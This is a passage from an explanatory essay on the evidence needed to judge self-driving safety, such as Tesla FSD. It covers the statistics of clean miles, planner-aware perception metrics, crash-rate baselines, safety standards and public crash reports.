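This is the most ambitious of the conclusions and needs the most support:

1. The driver would have noticed errors on the display.
2. A car that detects everything correctly drives safely.
3. The software will stay as it was.
4. The drives were numerous and varied enough to include rare failures.

Drivers are supposed to watch the road, so they see only a small part of what the display shows. They can still notice some dangerous errors from the car's behavior, since phantoms can cause sudden braking. But missing a pedestrian who stays on the pavement doesn't change how the car drives, so the driver never learns that the software would also have missed that person in the road.

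Correct detection isn't enough for safe driving, as the reported cases of FSD cars stopping at a red light and then driving through it suggest. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that its own score doesn't guarantee a safe system, because prediction and planning matter equally. It defends the score on the reasonable ground that a car must be aware of dangerous objects to avoid them. An error on the display is therefore stronger evidence against a system than a correct display is for it. The months of good driving may also be partly due to the driver, who may have prevented failures by taking over.

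Software updates weaken the evidence further. A driver who watched version 14 for a year has much less experience with version 15, which has a new driving network and a new display. Developers can say they test each version on the same recorded drives, but owners can't see the results.

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic.

### What clean miles show

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

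(1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn).

If a system has failure rate p, the chance of a clean record over n independent trials falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 10,000 clean miles the bound is 3/10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year could therefore see no failures for ten months with a system that fails three or four times a year on average. If the driver would notice only one failure in five, the bound rises to one failure in about 670 miles.

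Deaths are far rarer than that. NHTSA's early estimate for January to June 2026 is 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same months. The council counts deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA stops at 30 days. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025.

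By the rule of three, a system would have to drive 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national average of 1.02 per 100 million miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would need about 24,500 years to go that far. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND in 2016, and got 275 million miles because the rate was then 1.09. They concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, because test fleets would take tens or hundreds of years to cover the distance.

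No system will have a perfect record. If a system's true death rate were half the average driver's, it would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles, with 6 deaths where average drivers would have 12, before the upper bound on its estimated rate fell below the average.

Tesla's fleet has driven more than enough miles for a comparison with human drivers, though no single owner has. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports, from figures Tesla published in October 2026, that the fleet drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD engaged in twelve months. At the average US rate, that distance would produce about 97 deaths. It is still difficult to find a fair group of human drivers to compare with, and to separate what the software did from what the supervising driver did.

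### Frames, commutes and clips

A drive would contain far more evidence than its length suggests if the frames the software processes were independent. Half an hour at 36 frames a second is 64,800 frames. If they were independent and none contained an error, the bound would be one error in 21,600 frames.

They are not independent, because the van looks almost the same in one frame as in the next. Suppose those frames show 450 objects, one after another, each in view for four seconds, or 144 frames. If errors in frames of the same object have a correlation of 0.9, the number of independent frames they are worth is

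64,800 / (1 + 143 · 0.9), or about 500.

The bound becomes one error in 167. Counting miles has the same problem on a larger scale. Driving 10,000 miles on a 20-mile commute means passing the same junctions 500 times, often at the same time of day, which gives little information about a snowy road in another state.

Clips online are worse because nobody knows how many drives they come from. If a system fails on half of its drives and someone films five of them, the chance of getting at least one clean video is 97 percent. Clips of failures can make a system look worse than it is. A hundred failure clips in a month would be very few for Tesla's fleet, which averaged about 790 million FSD miles a month, but alarming for a company with ten cars.

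Favourable anecdotes can be true and still be weak evidence of how often a system fails. Nedelea reports Sawyer Merritt's account of a drive of about 25 minutes with version 15, in which the car braked for a person running across its path in a car park before Merritt had noticed them. This establishes that the system can brake in such a situation. But 25 minutes at 30 miles an hour is about 12 miles, so even if the system never failed on the drive, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above one in 4 miles.

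### Scores that take the plan into account

Engineers avoid some of these problems because they have ground truth and thousands of scenes. Their usual scores, mAP and NDS, can still mislead because they ignore where an object is in relation to the car's path.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to measure how much an error changes the car's plan. They trained a planning network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. It receives a map and the boxes from the past two seconds, and for moments up to four seconds ahead it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of the ground. The researchers run it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's. The score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up

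P · ln(P / Q)

over all cells and moments, where P is the probability with the true boxes and Q the probability with the detector's. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner has only two options, driving on and stopping, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it has the true boxes. If a phantom directly ahead changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, PKL is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If a phantom in a car park beside the road changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, PKL is about 0.002, though mAP would treat the two phantoms alike.

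When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed about the same regardless of which five, while PKL got worse if the deleted vehicles were close or fast. They also chose 75 scenes in which NDS and PKL ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' 730 answers agreed with PKL 79 percent of the time. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since the comments suggest that some workers misunderstood the task. The researchers also note that PKL gives little or no penalty for several phantom pedestrians in a scene where the car is waiting at a light, although they would matter to a robotaxi looking for its passenger. They recommend using PKL alongside other scores.

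Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change in the car's path is not the same as harm. A car may make a long detour around a cone that isn't in its way and do little harm, or move over only slightly and hit one that is. Suppose a needless emergency stop has a cost of 5 and hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 1,000. Stopping for a phantom pedestrian changes the path about as much as missing a real one and driving on, but the first error adds 5 to the cost, while the second adds 995 compared with stopping. Li and Yang therefore measure how an error changes the planner's own estimate of the costs of its options. Their method needs a planner with explicit costs, so it doesn't suit an end-to-end network, and if the planner's costs are wrong, the score will be too.

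More recent work concentrates on which way the error goes. A box one metre too far away gets the same score as a box one metre too close, but only the first makes the planner brake late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) deals with this by measuring the distance to an object's nearest surface instead of its centre. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give each part of the real object a weight of

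(distance to the object's centre / distance to that part)^α.

With α = 2, the rear of a lorry that stretches from 15 to 25 metres ahead has a weight of 1.78 and its front end 0.64, so a box that fails to cover the rear loses more than one that fails to cover the front. Adding a version of this measure (α = 4) to the training of SparseDrive, a driving network that detects objects and plans a path, cut the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, a reduction of nearly 30 percent. It also lowered NDS from 52.4 to 51.5, so anyone choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one that collided more.

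These collisions were calculated using recorded nuScenes scenes, where other traffic doesn't react, and 0.033 percentage points is about one path in 3,000. Each average comes from ten training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation. In the group's earlier simulations, the correlation between a detector's score and its collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS, and 0.93 for a combination of NDS with a score for boxes that are too far away or too small. So the ordinary scores also carry information about safety, but less than the combined score does.

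Kaul and colleagues translate errors into braking. For a stationary object at distance R and a car travelling at speed v, the deceleration needed to stop in time is

a = v² / (2 · (R − v · t)),

where t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h the van 30 metres ahead requires 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. If the software misses it until 15 metres, the car needs 8.9, close to the limit of its tyres. For phantoms, they multiply the average needless braking by the time the phantom lasts. One system produced fewer phantom cars than another on nuScenes (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have cost half as much speed again in total.

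In tests by Kaul and colleagues, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds they had set for serious ones. Not all of the rest were dangerous. On nuScenes, about 90 percent of the missed cars rated serious were outside the self-driving car's own path, because the filter ignores lanes and so includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. The researchers recommend the method for finding failures to examine more closely, but say it isn't suitable for certifying a system as safe.

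### What assessors use

Crash rates are the most direct evidence of safety, but how they compare depends heavily on the baseline. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash. Tesla Mag's figures for North America allow three comparisons.

| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD (6.0 million miles) |
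|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 9.1 times |
| Tesla driven by hand, without active safety features | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |

Tesla advertises the ninefold figure. *Tesla's FSD '32,000 lives saved' claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026) includes the objection that the average American vehicle is older and has fewer safety features. The article relays a Reuters investigation into statistics that Tesla gave European regulators, and says those figures helped secure the Dutch approval.

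The threefold figure is fairer but still not a matched comparison, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Suppose that every car, with or without FSD, crashes once per million miles in cities and once per four million on motorways. If 42 percent of FSD miles but 70 percent of hand-driven miles are in cities, FSD will appear 27 percent safer even though it makes no difference. Tesla partly addresses this by publishing a separate comparison for roads other than motorways, where it claims six times fewer collisions than the US average. A matched baseline would also need to account for weather, time of day, the age of the car, and drivers who take over when things get difficult.

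A change in the mix of city and motorway miles can also make a system look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that the city share of FSD miles rose from 36 to 42 percent in a year. In the example above, that alone would raise the crash rate by about 9 percent. Motorhead argues that safety really has declined, because crashes in the federal data have grown faster than miles driven. Between January and September 2026, Tesla's driver assistance was involved in 536 motorway crashes in which airbags deployed, up 160 percent on a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186 percent. More city driving doesn't easily explain the rise on motorways, but the crash counts include Autopilot, and Tesla's published FSD mileage does not.

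Robotaxis are also hard to compare with human drivers. Tesla's drove about 500,000 miles between June and November 2025 and had nine reported collisions, according to an Electrek analysis relayed in Boshouwers's *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. Human drivers have one reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' rate nine times as high. Electrek adjusted the human rate to one crash per 200,000 miles to include unreported crashes, which makes the robotaxis' rate almost four times as high. With only nine collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 7 times that adjusted human rate. All of these cars had a safety monitor on board, who may have prevented other collisions. Waymo, with about 125 million driverless miles by then, had reported lower collision rates than human drivers.

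RAND's researchers suggested adding other methods to road tests, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. In a scenario test, a dummy child might run out from behind a parked car while the tester varies the speed, the light and the child's clothes. The rule of three is less demanding here, because 60 varied runs without a collision put the failure rate in that scenario below about 5 percent, but the test covers only situations that someone has thought of.

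Two standards describe how to combine such evidence. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera blinded by the sun. Developers following it sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to a system like FSD (Supervised). It requires a safety case (a structured argument linking each safety claim to evidence), independent assessment, and continued monitoring once the vehicles are in use, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

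In a safety case, a claim such as "the system detects pedestrians at 50 metres at night" would need logs from many night drives, checked against lidar or another independent record. An overlay of one detected pedestrian would illustrate the claim but add almost no evidence for it. If an overlay showed a missed pedestrian, the assessor would ask how many others the system had missed.

### What the public can check

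NHTSA's standing order on crash reports covers, among others, fatal crashes in which Level 2 driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, but the public versions of the reports omit a great deal. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched news reports to the federal data and found that Tesla's report marks the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted most of the rest of the report.

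"Engaged" doesn't mean the system caused the crash. The system could have steered off the road, or the driver could have taken over and swerved. Tesla has the logs and video, which could probably settle which happened. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same uncertainty after a Model Y turning left killed a teacher from Batavia. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds cases from the same investigation.

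The totals are public but hard to interpret. Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four were fatal, and none of those four had been publicly linked to the system before. At the average US rate, the 790 million miles driven on FSD in an average month would produce about eight deaths. But that comparison is no better than Tesla's own. It compares new, supervised cars that drive many motorway miles with all traffic, and it leaves out Autopilot miles, though the four crashes may have involved Autopilot.

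Tesla's claim for version 15 is even harder to check. In November 2026 the company claimed a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to take over to avoid something serious. Nedelea points out that Tesla gave neither the starting figure nor the conditions. If the previous version went 500 miles between critical interventions, the new one would go 12,500, and an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would still face about one a year. If the previous version went 10,000 miles, the new one would go 250,000.

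The ratio is also uncertain if it rests on few interventions. If Tesla compared 25 interventions with one over the same distance, the true improvement could be anywhere from fourfold to more than a thousandfold. Tesla hasn't published how it decides that an intervention was critical, either. If it published the number of miles between interventions, outsiders could begin to test the claim. To support a figure of 12,500 miles at 95 percent confidence, they would need to drive about 37,500 miles without an intervention.

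### What pictures are good for

Pictures are much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. When Philion and colleagues ranked a leading detector's results by PKL, the scene with the worst score contained a phantom right in front of the car, which made the lorry ahead seem to be reversing. The scene could be located by its score, but understanding the error took a drawing. An engineer who has seen one such case can search the logs for more and check whether the next version of the detector still makes the mistake.

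They are also valuable after a crash, when the question is about one event rather than rates. The overlay from Key Largo established that the software had detected the parked car, which crash statistics could not have shown. For this purpose, the drawing has to come from the car's own records, and the software version, threshold and timing have to be known.

A single picture can disprove a general claim. One authenticated recording of FSD losing the car ahead in fog would disprove Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", even if a thousand other recordings showed it driving well in fog. Claims about rates are harder to disprove this way. A clip of a version 15 car running a red light and a clip of a perfect drive are both compatible with a 25-fold improvement.
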